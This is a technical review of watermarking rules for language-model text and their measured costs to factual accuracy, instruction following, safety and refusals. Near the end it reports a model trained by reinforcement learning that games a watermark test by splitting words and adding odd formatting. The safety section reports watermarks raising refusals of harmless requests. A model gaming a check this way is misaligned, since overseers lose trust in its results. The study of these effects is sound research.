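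They tested six rules. Four were the green list, SWEET, Gumbel-Max and a version of SynthID-Text. The fifth, DiPmark, lays the token probabilities end to end in a random order set by the key, discards the first half of the total probability and doubles the rest. If two tokens have probabilities of 95% and 5%, the less likely one gets 10% under half of the keys and zero under the others, which averages 5%. The sixth, GumbelSoft, adds a second random draw to Gumbel-Max so that repeated answers vary more.

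To compare the rules fairly, Ye and colleagues adjusted each one's strength until the detector caught 50%, 90% or 98% of marked answers with a 1% false-alarm rate. The table gives the loss in percentage points.

| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B, 50% detected | Llama, 90% | Llama, 98% | Mistral-7B, 90% | Qwen2.5-14B, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| SWEET | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 15.6 | 15.7 |
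| GumbelSoft | 2.0 | 8.3 | 18.2 | 8.7 | 8.1 |
| DiPmark | 0.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Gumbel-Max | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| SynthID-style | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

The green-list rule harmed numbers and dates most. SWEET did no better, although it leaves predictable steps unmarked. Ye and colleagues found that many factual tokens had an entropy above SWEET's threshold, as "12" might if the passage contained two dates. SWEET also marks fewer tokens, so it may need a larger bonus to reach the same detection rate.

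Some of the errors were hard to spot. In one example, the case was *Doe v. Smith* in the passage but *Doe v. Smithson* in the answer with the SynthID-style watermark. That answer had a lower perplexity than the correct unmarked one, so a fluency check would have ranked it higher.

The test was easier than most real uses of retrieval because the prompt contained one short passage that always held the answer. A real search often returns several long documents, some of them irrelevant.

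### Pressure on the fact and drift before it

Ye and colleagues propose two causes. The watermark can act directly on the factual token, for example by giving "21" a bonus and "12" none. It can also change earlier words, as when it replaces "meeting" with "session", and the new wording can make the model rely less on the passage when it generates the date.

To measure reliance on the passage, they used the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. They added up the weights on the tokens in the passage that state the requested fact, and ran three tests:

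1. They marked the ordinary words of an answer but left the factual tokens unmarked. Attention to the fact still fell as the watermark in the preceding words became easier to detect.
2. They asked three questions in one prompt and moved the target question from first to last place. With a watermark, attention to the fact was lower when the question came later. Without one, its position mattered much less.
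3. They removed the watermark's effect on factual tokens and measured the remaining errors at each point in the answer. Those errors increased with length, and after about 70 tokens they outnumbered the errors that the change had prevented.

The tests support the idea that answers drift from the passage under the green-list rule, but damaged text may have caused more of this drift than harmless synonyms did. At 90% detection, the rule raised average perplexity from 1.45 to 12.98. One marked answer about a patient's blood sugar included the words "glucrose" and "milligrm/dltrange". Errors like these may cause a model to drift for reasons that would not apply to a harmless synonym such as "session".

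### Two repairs

The first repair protects factual tokens. Before the model answers, software collects the names, numbers, dates and other factual terms in the passage. The watermark then leaves those tokens' scores unchanged at every step.

The second repair counteracts drift by increasing the model's attention to the facts in the passage. The size of the increase depends on how far the answer has progressed and how strong its watermark is so far. Ye and colleagues fitted this relationship on separate data. A provider needs access to the model's internal calculations to use this repair.

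They readjusted the watermark's strength after each repair to keep the detection rate the same. The table shows the remaining loss on Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

| Rule | 90% detected, no repair | Token repair | Both repairs | 98% detected, no repair | Token repair | Both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 12.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| SWEET | 15.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 23.1 | 8.6 | 5.5 |
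| GumbelSoft | 8.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 18.2 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| DiPmark | 6.8 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 8.7 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Gumbel-Max | 3.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| SynthID-style | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

At 90% detection, the two repairs together removed 93% of the green-list loss and barely slowed generation. DeCoRe, a general method for reducing factual errors, left a loss of 3.2 points and ran about a quarter slower than the green-list rule alone. Even with both repairs, the perplexity of green-list answers was 5.35, nearly four times that of unmarked ones.

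The green-list rule still lost 6.3 points at 98% detection. The repairs cannot rebuild an answer that has already gone wrong. In the blood-sugar example, they restored the fasting range of 145–162 mg/dL, but the model then wrote that the other values were not listed, although the passage gave them.

The formula for the token repair can also raise the error rate when the wrong answer is not in the passage. If "12" and "21" both appear in the passage, neither gets a green-list bonus, and the error rate in the earlier example returns to 5%. If only "12" appears, "21" can still get the bonus but "12" cannot. At a bonus of 2, the error rate would be 16.5%, compared with 9.7% without the repair. The large measured gains suggest that most wrong answers came from elsewhere in the passage, or that the software switched the watermark off for the whole step.

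The success of the repairs doesn't prove that the watermark caused the errors. Applied literally to Gumbel-Max, the formula removes the random numbers from tokens found in the passage, so the model always picks the most likely of them. It would then never write "21", which the unmarked model writes 5% of the time. Extra attention to the facts might also improve unmarked answers, but Ye and colleagues give no results for that.

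### Why distortion-free rules should not lose accuracy

If a rule preserves the probability of every whole answer when averaged over keys, it cannot change average accuracy. DiPmark, Gumbel-Max and SynthID-Text with two candidates per match are designed to meet this condition, yet all three lost accuracy in every test. (GumbelSoft is not a counterexample, because it gives up the guarantee for single answers, as Guo and colleagues point out.)

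Ye and colleagues reply that an individual marked answer can stray from the passage even if the rule preserves probabilities on average. That explains why individual answers change, but not why more of them get worse than better. Ye and colleagues counted both kinds of change for three other rules at 90% detection. With a distortion-free rule by Hu and colleagues, 7.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right.

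The drop in attention is surprising for the same reason. The prompt and the words so far determine the attention weights, so a rule that preserves the probabilities of whole answers also preserves average attention at each position. If attention fell overall under such a rule, either the rule did not preserve those probabilities in this experiment or the keys used were unrepresentative.

The appendix of Ye and colleagues' paper settles only some of the relevant details:

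| Detail | Why it matters | What Ye and colleagues state |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | At zero, a distortion-free rule carries no signal | 0.7 |
| Other sampling filters | The watermark must come after them | Top-p 0.9, top-k 40, a repetition penalty and a ban on repeated three-token phrases, but not the order |
| Strength | Stronger settings can distort the output | Tuned to each detection rate, without defining strength for Gumbel-Max |
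| Repeated contexts | They reuse random values within an answer | Not stated |
| Number of keys | The guarantee is an average over keys | Not stated |
| Two unmarked runs | They show how much accuracy varies without a watermark | None reported |

### Which explanations remain

The most likely explanation is that some of the rules were no longer distortion-free at the strengths used. Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, tested the same Llama model on medical exam questions. At distortion-free settings, the detector caught 91.4% of answers marked with Gumbel-Max, 85.9% with SynthID-Text and 83.8% with DiPmark. Those answers were typically 250 to 450 words long. Ye and colleagues allowed at most 300 tokens, and reaching 98% detection on these shorter answers probably required stronger settings.

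Gumbel-Max becomes stronger, but no longer distortion-free, if the software gives the random numbers more weight than the model's probabilities. The same happens to SynthID-Text with more than two candidates per match. Rieff and colleagues measured UltraMedical-70B's accuracy at 87.0% with two candidates and 63.1% at the strongest SynthID-Text setting. Strengthening the watermarks in this way would explain why the losses Ye and colleagues found grew with the detection rate. But it is unclear how they could have strengthened DiPmark, which had the largest loss of the three.

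The order of the sampling steps could cause losses even at normal strength. Suppose the right number has a probability of 92% and a wrong one 8%. Top-p sampling at 90% removes the wrong number, so the unmarked model never writes it. If DiPmark acts first, it raises the wrong number to 16% under half of the keys, which lowers the right number to 84%. Top-p then keeps both, and the error rate averages 8% across keys. If top-p acts first, the error rate stays at zero.

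Repeated contexts can explain a loss only if the rule looks back one or two tokens, because the ban on repeated three-token phrases prevents any longer context from occurring twice in an answer.

A single unlucky key could also explain the lost accuracy, since answers to different questions can receive the same random numbers after a shared phrase such as "The date is". *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) found that some keys raise the scores of many unrelated texts because they favour common phrases. A four-token context mostly removed this effect, except in text with long repeated phrases. Such a key could also distort an intended 1% false-alarm rate. But a key should raise accuracy about as often as it lowers it, and all 27 of Ye and colleagues' results for DiPmark, Gumbel-Max and SynthID-style marking show lower accuracy.

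Chance could account for some of the smaller losses. The rule by Hu and colleagues had a net loss of 3.6 points, with a published 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 3.9. If the 1,000 pairs were independent, the interval should be much wider, at about 1.6 to 5.6. With a similar number of changed answers, the SynthID-style loss of 2.7 points would be barely distinguishable from zero, while DiPmark's loss of 6.8 points would be clearly distinguishable.

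A second unmarked run would also show whether the choice of questions favoured the first unmarked run. If a model answers each question correctly 96% of the time, and researchers keep only the questions it got right in the first run, its accuracy will drop by about 4 points in the second. Ye and colleagues cannot have applied this filter fully, because some of their unmarked answers were wrong, but a partial filter would cause a smaller drop.

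Other experiments fit the theory better. Rieff and colleagues tested distortion-free settings without supplying documents. The settings raised accuracy in nine of 18 combinations of model and rule and lowered it in the other nine, with an average change of −0.4 points. Wu and colleagues tested summaries, which depend on a supplied text, as answers from retrieved documents do. They used ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary and would hardly change if a date were wrong. The score was 0.381 without a watermark, 0.378 with SynthID-Text and 0.362 with a green-list bonus of 2.

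To settle the question, someone would need to repeat Ye and colleagues' experiment with many keys, apply an unmodified distortion-free rule after all the sampling filters, and include a second unmarked run. They would also need to report the resulting detection rate without raising the strength to reach a target. Until then, a provider who needs exact facts should use an unmodified distortion-free rule at its normal strength and accept weaker detection on short answers.

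### Medical text

Hastuti and colleagues raised the concern about facts a year earlier. They compared four watermarking rules on three medical tasks: continuing a passage, answering a question and summarising a patient's question. GPT-4o scored the text for coherence, relevance and factual accuracy. Averaged over rules and tasks, the watermarks lowered relevance by 12.4%, coherence by 11.6% and factual accuracy by 11.1%. Factual accuracy fell about as much as coherence, although Hastuti and colleagues conclude that watermarking often harms factual accuracy more.

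Some disease names in the marked text did not match the meaning of those in a reference text. The share of such names rose by 3.1 percentage points with the green list, 3.2 with SWEET, 1.8 with EXP-Edit and 0.6 with DiPmark. In one case, a passage about the decongestant pseudoephedrine continued with amphetamine.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Hastuti and colleagues used default settings, so the rules had different detection rates. In the passage-continuation test on Meditron-7B, EXP-Edit raised perplexity from 9.7 to 26.6, although in theory it is distortion-free for single answers. In Wu and colleagues' summaries, it barely changed perplexity (6.2 compared with 6.4). The watermark may therefore not have been the only difference in the medical comparison.

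Rieff and colleagues call the medical study's findings unreliable because it used chat models without their intended prompt format and had no paired unmarked answers for measuring invented facts. They also state that it limited outputs to 25 tokens, whereas Hastuti and colleagues describe answers of about 200 tokens. The study gives a reason to check medical facts in marked text, but it does not reliably estimate how often a watermark changes them.

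## Measuring the cost to instruction following

Nobody seems to have published a test of a keyed watermark on IFEval, a standard benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Researchers have measured how watermarks affect maths, coding, translation, safety and user ratings. A model can solve a maths problem and still ignore a request to answer in under 50 words, so these tests do not isolate instruction following. Most were also too small to detect a loss of one or two percentage points.

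### How to run a fair test

Zhou and colleagues published IFEval in 2023. Its 541 prompts contain instructions such as using certain keywords, formatting the answer as JSON or replying in a given language (*Got Compute, but No Data*, 2025). There are 25 types of instruction (*InternLM2 Technical Report*, 2024). One score counts the prompts on which the model follows every instruction, and another counts the individual instructions it follows. Each has a strict version and a loose one that allows minor differences.

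A test of a watermark could use these prompts as follows:

1. Generate unmarked answers to every prompt in two separate batches, with the sampling settings that users get.
2. Generate marked answers to the same prompts with each rule, running the whole set once under each of about 20 keys. Each unmarked batch needs the same number of answers per prompt.
3. Set the rules so that their detectors catch the same share of these answers at the same false-alarm rate.
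4. Compare compliance prompt by prompt, and report the average difference with its margin of error.

The scores of the two unmarked batches should differ only by chance. If they differ by more than that, something other than the watermark is affecting them, such as prompts that favoured the first batch.

The test needs many keys because a distortion-free rule preserves compliance only on average across keys. With a single key, Gumbel-Max also gives the same answer to a prompt every time, so 20 answers would be no more informative than one. The spread of scores between keys shows how much a provider's results could depend on its key.

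The researcher should compare rules at equal detection rates. Otherwise, a green-list rule with a tiny bonus could look harmless only because it carries no usable signal. The researcher should match the rates by weakening the rules that distort the text, because strengthening a distortion-free rule beyond its normal setting can remove the guarantee being tested.

### How many answers the test needs

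Suppose the unmarked model follows all the instructions in 80% of its answers, and the marked model does so in 79%. If the two groups of answers are independent, the number needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.79 × 0.21) / 0.01² ≈ 25,600

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real one-point drop (80% power). Detecting a drop half as large requires a sample about four times as large.

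With one answer to each of 541 prompts, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 4.8 points. A watermark could therefore lower compliance by four points without producing a statistically significant result.

A drop of a given size takes fewer answers to detect when models almost always follow the instruction, because there is less random variation near 100%. *Eureka* (2024) found that the strongest models of the time followed every instruction on 80% to 82% of prompts, but came close to 100% on certain types of instruction, such as the language of the reply. Detecting a drop from 99% to 98% takes about 2,300 answers per group.

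### What pairing and repetition add

Comparing answers to the same prompt removes the variation that comes from some prompts being harder than others. Let b be the share of prompts on which only the unmarked answer complies, and c the share on which only the marked one does. The estimated loss is b − c, and its standard error with n prompts is

√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Prompts where both answers comply or both fail don't count toward b or c. Suppose a model always passes 60% of prompts, always fails 10%, and passes the remaining 30% two times out of three, for an average of 80%. If the watermark has no effect, two answers to the same prompt disagree on 13.3% of prompts, and the margin of error is 3.1 points instead of the 4.8 points without pairing. If the model had an 80% chance of passing every prompt, pairing would not reduce the margin of error.

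Repeated sampling narrows the margin further:

| Design with 541 prompts | Answers per group | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per prompt, not paired | 541 | ±4.8 points |
| One answer per prompt, paired | 541 | ±3.1 points |
| 20 answers per prompt, paired | 10,820 | ±0.7 points |

The last design has about 80% power to detect a one-point drop on these particular prompts, but repeating the prompts does not measure the effect on others. If the watermark's true effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average effect on prompts of this kind is uncertain by at least 0.8 points, however many answers the researcher collects per prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, the total margin of error is about 1.1 points. Shared random numbers under each key can widen this margin further, which is another reason to report the scores for each key separately.

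More prompts would help, and rewording the existing ones is an easy way to get them, though it also makes the test harder. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), one open model passed 92.1% of the original IFEval prompts, but only 71.0% when it had to succeed on ten variants of each. A watermark test could use this stricter score, though ten variants of one prompt are less informative than ten unrelated prompts.

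### What earlier benchmark tests measured

Early tests often judged watermarks by perplexity, which can miss the damage a watermark does. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) reports that Ajith, Singh and Pruthi found in 2024 that perplexity could not reliably predict losses on practical tasks. According to *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi), the 2024 study found losses of 10% to 20% on classification and 5% to 15% on tasks that required writing. Repetition can lower perplexity, so *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) also counts repeated three-token phrases.

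Most recent papers add benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths or code. *MarkTune* (2025) used one benchmark each for general knowledge, maths and programming. *DualGuard* (2025) used four tasks from WaterBench, a 2024 collection of watermark tests by Tu and colleagues, with answer length limits from 16 to 512 tokens. *DualGuard*'s watermark lowered the average score by about 0.43%.

Multiple-choice benchmarks can be misleading because many of them compare the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers, without drawing any tokens. A watermark that acts only when the software draws a token cannot change such a score, so *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) tested only tasks in which the model writes its answer. It found no significant change in Llama models' scores on trivia, maths and programming. Bakshi and colleagues could use multiple-choice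 tests because their watermark changes the model's weights, and they also found no significant loss.

Sampling settings also affect how much a watermark harms performance. *DenMark* (2026) tested five watermarks on LLaDA1.5-8B, a diffusion language model, at a temperature of 0.1. The average score over four full benchmarks fell from 70.6% to between 63.0% and 68.9%. A green-list rule lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 64.0% to 52.6%. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that probabilities are so concentrated at this temperature that a watermark has to distort the output heavily to carry a signal. The results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary chatbot settings, but they show how watermarking affects performance when the output has almost no freedom to vary.

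A test can also vary the strength of the watermark, because a steady decline in scores is harder to attribute to chance than a single low score. In *BiMark* (2025), BLEU scores for translations fell from 21.9 without a watermark to 21.4 with a green-list bonus of 1 and 20.7 with a bonus of 1.5.

*WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested four multi-bit rules on three instruction-tuned models. On maths problems, all 12 combinations scored 0.5 to 15.7 points below the same model unmarked. BiMark, which is distortion-free by design, lost 3 to 8 points. These comparisons are not independent, because all four rules share one unmarked score for each model. If that score were unusually high, all four rules would look harmful, and testing a second unmarked batch would reveal the problem.

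### SimpleMark and the limits of small benchmarks

Kim and colleagues designed SimpleMark to limit the distortion under every key, rather than only on average. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It keeps the 53 most likely tokens and uses the key and the preceding tokens to number them from 0 to 52 in random order.
2. It takes the next symbol of the message, which an error-correcting code has turned into numbers from 0 to 52. It adds a keyed random number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 53. The result identifies one target token.
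3. It raises the target's probability as far as a fixed distortion limit allows, and lowers the others in proportion. With a total variation limit of 0.05, the target can gain at most five percentage points.
4. If necessary, it reduces this gain so that the target's probability grows by a factor of at most 1,500.

The cap in the last step matters because the target is usually a very unlikely token. Suppose the target has a probability of one in a million. Without the cap, the model would write it about 5% of the time, even when another token was almost certain. The cap reduces this to 0.15%. In the reasoning tests, the cap applied at about 91% of steps.

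Under any key, the total probability of invalid tokens can rise by at most five percentage points per step, but this guarantees little about a whole answer. Kim and colleagues prove that if the steps are independent, the total variation distance over n steps is at most 1 − 0.95^n, which is 40% for ten steps and 99% for 100. The cap keeps the actual distortion lower in most steps, but measuring the harm to a long answer still requires an experiment.

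The experiment tested Qwen3.5-9B on four benchmarks: GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition). The model answered each problem once per setting. The marked runs used two versions of SimpleMark, ArcMark and BiMark, each with a 3-bit and an 8-bit payload. The margins in the table were calculated as if the marked and unmarked answers were independent, because the published totals do not allow a paired comparison.

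| Benchmark | Problems | Solved, unmarked | Range over eight marked runs | Margin for one comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 300 | 90.7% | 90.0–93.0% | ±4.6 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 55.6% | 47.5–56.6% | ±9.8 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 100 | 36.0% | 33.0–41.0% | ±13 points |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 26.7% | 23.3–36.7% | ±22 points |

Kim and colleagues conclude that SimpleMark does not reduce reasoning performance, but the results are also compatible with a loss of several percentage points. Over all 628 problems, the unmarked model solved 426, and the four SimpleMark runs solved between 424 and 431. The margin of error on this comparison is about 4.5 points, so the test makes a loss of more than five points unlikely but cannot rule out a loss of two.

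Results from a second model, Llama3.1-8B, show how large the random differences can be. It solved 56 of the 198 GPQA problems without a watermark. With one version of SimpleMark, it solved 42 with the 3-bit payload and 61 with the 8-bit payload. The drop to 42 is seven percentage points but is within the margin of error. Guessing among four options would give about 50 correct answers, so this model's score could hardly show any harm from the watermark.

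### The live test of SynthID-Text

Dathathri and colleagues reported a far larger test in 2024. They served some Gemini responses with the SynthID-Text watermark and others without it, and compared how often users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Across about 20 million responses, they found no significant difference.

If a program had checked every response against an instruction, a test of this size would have had a margin of error below 0.04 percentage points. But most users never rate a response. If users rated 1% of responses, each group would have about 100,000 ratings, and the margin of error on the share of positive ratings would be about 0.35 points. That is still precise, but ratings measure compliance poorly. A user may not notice that a summary ran ten words over its limit, and a rare failure on strict formats could go unnoticed among millions of ordinary conversations. The test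 makes a large general loss of quality unlikely for that version of SynthID-Text.

### Safety, truthfulness and refusals

Verma and colleagues tested behaviour that developers train into a model, rather than how well it follows instructions in the prompt. They compared unmarked answers with answers marked by either the green-list rule or Gumbel-Max, at a temperature of 1. They had GPT-4o-mini rate truthfulness from 0 to 5, and counted unsafe answers to 3,819 harmful requests and refusals of 680 harmless ones, such as "How to kill a Python process".

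Truthfulness fell for all four models in the main test, and more with the green-list rule than with Gumbel-Max. The effects on safety went in different directions:

- Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers but refused more harmless requests. Such refusals rose by 14.2% with the green list and 43.5% with Gumbel-Max.
- Qwen2-7B refused fewer harmless requests, by 7.0% and 9.1%, and gave more unsafe answers, by 1.2% and 3.9%.
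- Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave more unsafe answers, while their refusals of harmless requests hardly changed.

Without a watermark, Phi-3-Mini refused about 100 of the 680 harmless requests. If the percentages are relative to that number, the green list added about 14 refusals, which could be due to chance, and Gumbel-Max added about 44, which probably was not.

Larger models were not consistently less affected by these shifts. Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-27B gave more unsafe answers under both rules, while Qwen2.5-14B became more cautious under the green list. Truthfulness fell substantially for Mistral but barely changed for the other two.

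The green-list results are easy to explain, because the bonus can favour or disfavour words a model uses to refuse. The Gumbel-Max results are more surprising, since the rule should preserve the rate of unsafe answers averaged across keys. Verma and colleagues suggest that the rule changes the path an individual answer takes, but this alone would not change the average.

The changes in refusals could be a result of testing with only one key, or very few. A model's first few words, such as "I cannot" or "Sure", often determine whether it refuses. The chat format puts the same tokens just before every answer, so if a rule hashes only those tokens, one key can favour the same opening word in every conversation, as in the earlier example of yes-or-no replies. This would produce large shifts whose direction depends on the model and the key, but it does not easily explain why truthfulness fell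 on all four main models. Repeating the test with many keys would show whether the average across keys changes.

### Recovery by choosing among candidates

Verma and colleagues propose generating several marked answers and keeping the one that a reward model trained on human preferences scores highest. For Gumbel-Max, they used their modified version, which adds a second random draw and loses the distortion-free guarantee. With two to four candidates, truthfulness generally returned to or exceeded the level of a single unmarked answer, and the models gave fewer unsafe answers. Choosing the candidate with the lowest perplexity did not reliably help.

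Their theory assumes that reward scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the watermark lowers the average score by ε, the best of n marked answers differs from one unmarked answer by at least

σ√(ln n) / √(π ln 2) − ε

For two candidates, the first term is 0.56σ, so choosing between them makes up for any average loss up to that size.

However, the comparison gives the marked model several attempts and the unmarked model only one. Choosing the best of several unmarked answers would raise their score too. Verma and colleagues found no significant difference in the spread of scores with and without a watermark, so on their assumptions the selection raises both averages equally and the gap of ε remains. The method can still restore the quality that users had before the watermark.

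Choosing between two candidates hardly affected detection. For Llama-8B with the green list, the miss rate was 6.5% without the choice and 6.4% with it, at a false-alarm rate of 5.9%. Generating two candidates takes about twice as much compute, plus the compute to run the reward model. For instructions that a program can check, the program could select the answer in place of the reward model.

### When the watermark is itself an instruction

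A conference, school or publisher that cannot change how a model samples text can still ask the model to mark its own text. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an in-context watermark. It reports that ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, used a similar method to detect 795 AI-generated peer reviews, about 1% of the total.

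Their benchmark, ICWBench, uses 500 open-ended questions and three kinds of instruction:

- use tokens from a given list more often
- use more words that start with certain letters
- make the first letters of successive sentences spell a given string

A statistical test checks each answer for the signal. Two other language models measure the answer's perplexity, and GPT-4o-mini rates its relevance, clarity, informativeness and accuracy from 1 to 5. For some of the 14 models, the table shows the share of marked answers that the test detects at a 1% false-alarm rate. It also gives quality figures for the starting-letter instruction.

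| Model | Token list | Starting letters | Perplexity | Rating | Sentence letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0% | 100% | 67.6 | 3.94 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 98.3% | 7.0 | 4.92 | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.0% | 54.9% | 8.2 | 4.97 | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.0% | 26.0% | 4.4 | 4.91 | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.0% | 3.6% | 3.5 | 4.86 | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 94.1% | 99.6% | 5.0 | 4.88 | 98.5% |

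Every untrained model followed the token-list instruction too weakly. The answers stayed fluent, but the best detection rate was only 12%. Gemini 3 Pro followed the starting-letter instruction too strongly, using so many words starting with the right letters that its text's perplexity rose from 4.3 to 67.6. Claude Opus 4.5 was almost as detectable on that instruction without a comparable loss of quality, so a strong signal did not require such poor text. The sentence-letter instruction was easiest for most models, perhaps because it restricts only the start of each sentence.

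Liu and colleagues then trained two open models in two stages. In the first, one copy of the model is given only the question, while the software adds a bonus to the tokens the watermark favours. A second copy is given the question and the watermark instruction, and learns to reproduce the first copy's probabilities. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards answers that score highly on the statistical test.

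Averaged over the three instructions, detection rose from 10.0% to 97.4% for Qwen3-14B and from 33.7% to 96.8% for GPT-OSS-20B. Ratings changed by less than 0.1 points on each instruction, but they may be too coarse to show a small loss because nearly all were already close to 5. Perplexity rose in every case, and for Qwen3-14B on the token-list instruction it roughly doubled, from 2.8 to 5.7. This is expected because the first stage trains the model to imitate text generated with a green-list bonus.

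Qwen3-14B, trained with reinforcement learning but without the first stage, satisfied the test without serving its purpose. It reached a detection rate of 99.4% on the sentence-letter instruction by splitting words and adding odd formatting so that the required letters appeared in the positions the test checked.

ICWBench measures how well a model follows the watermark instruction and the general quality of its answer. It does not measure whether the model still follows the user's other instructions, which can conflict directly with the watermark. For example, a user may ask for an answer that begins with "Yes" when the watermark requires the first sentence to start with "M". Adding the watermark instructions to IFEval prompts would show how often the model breaks each instruction to follow the other.
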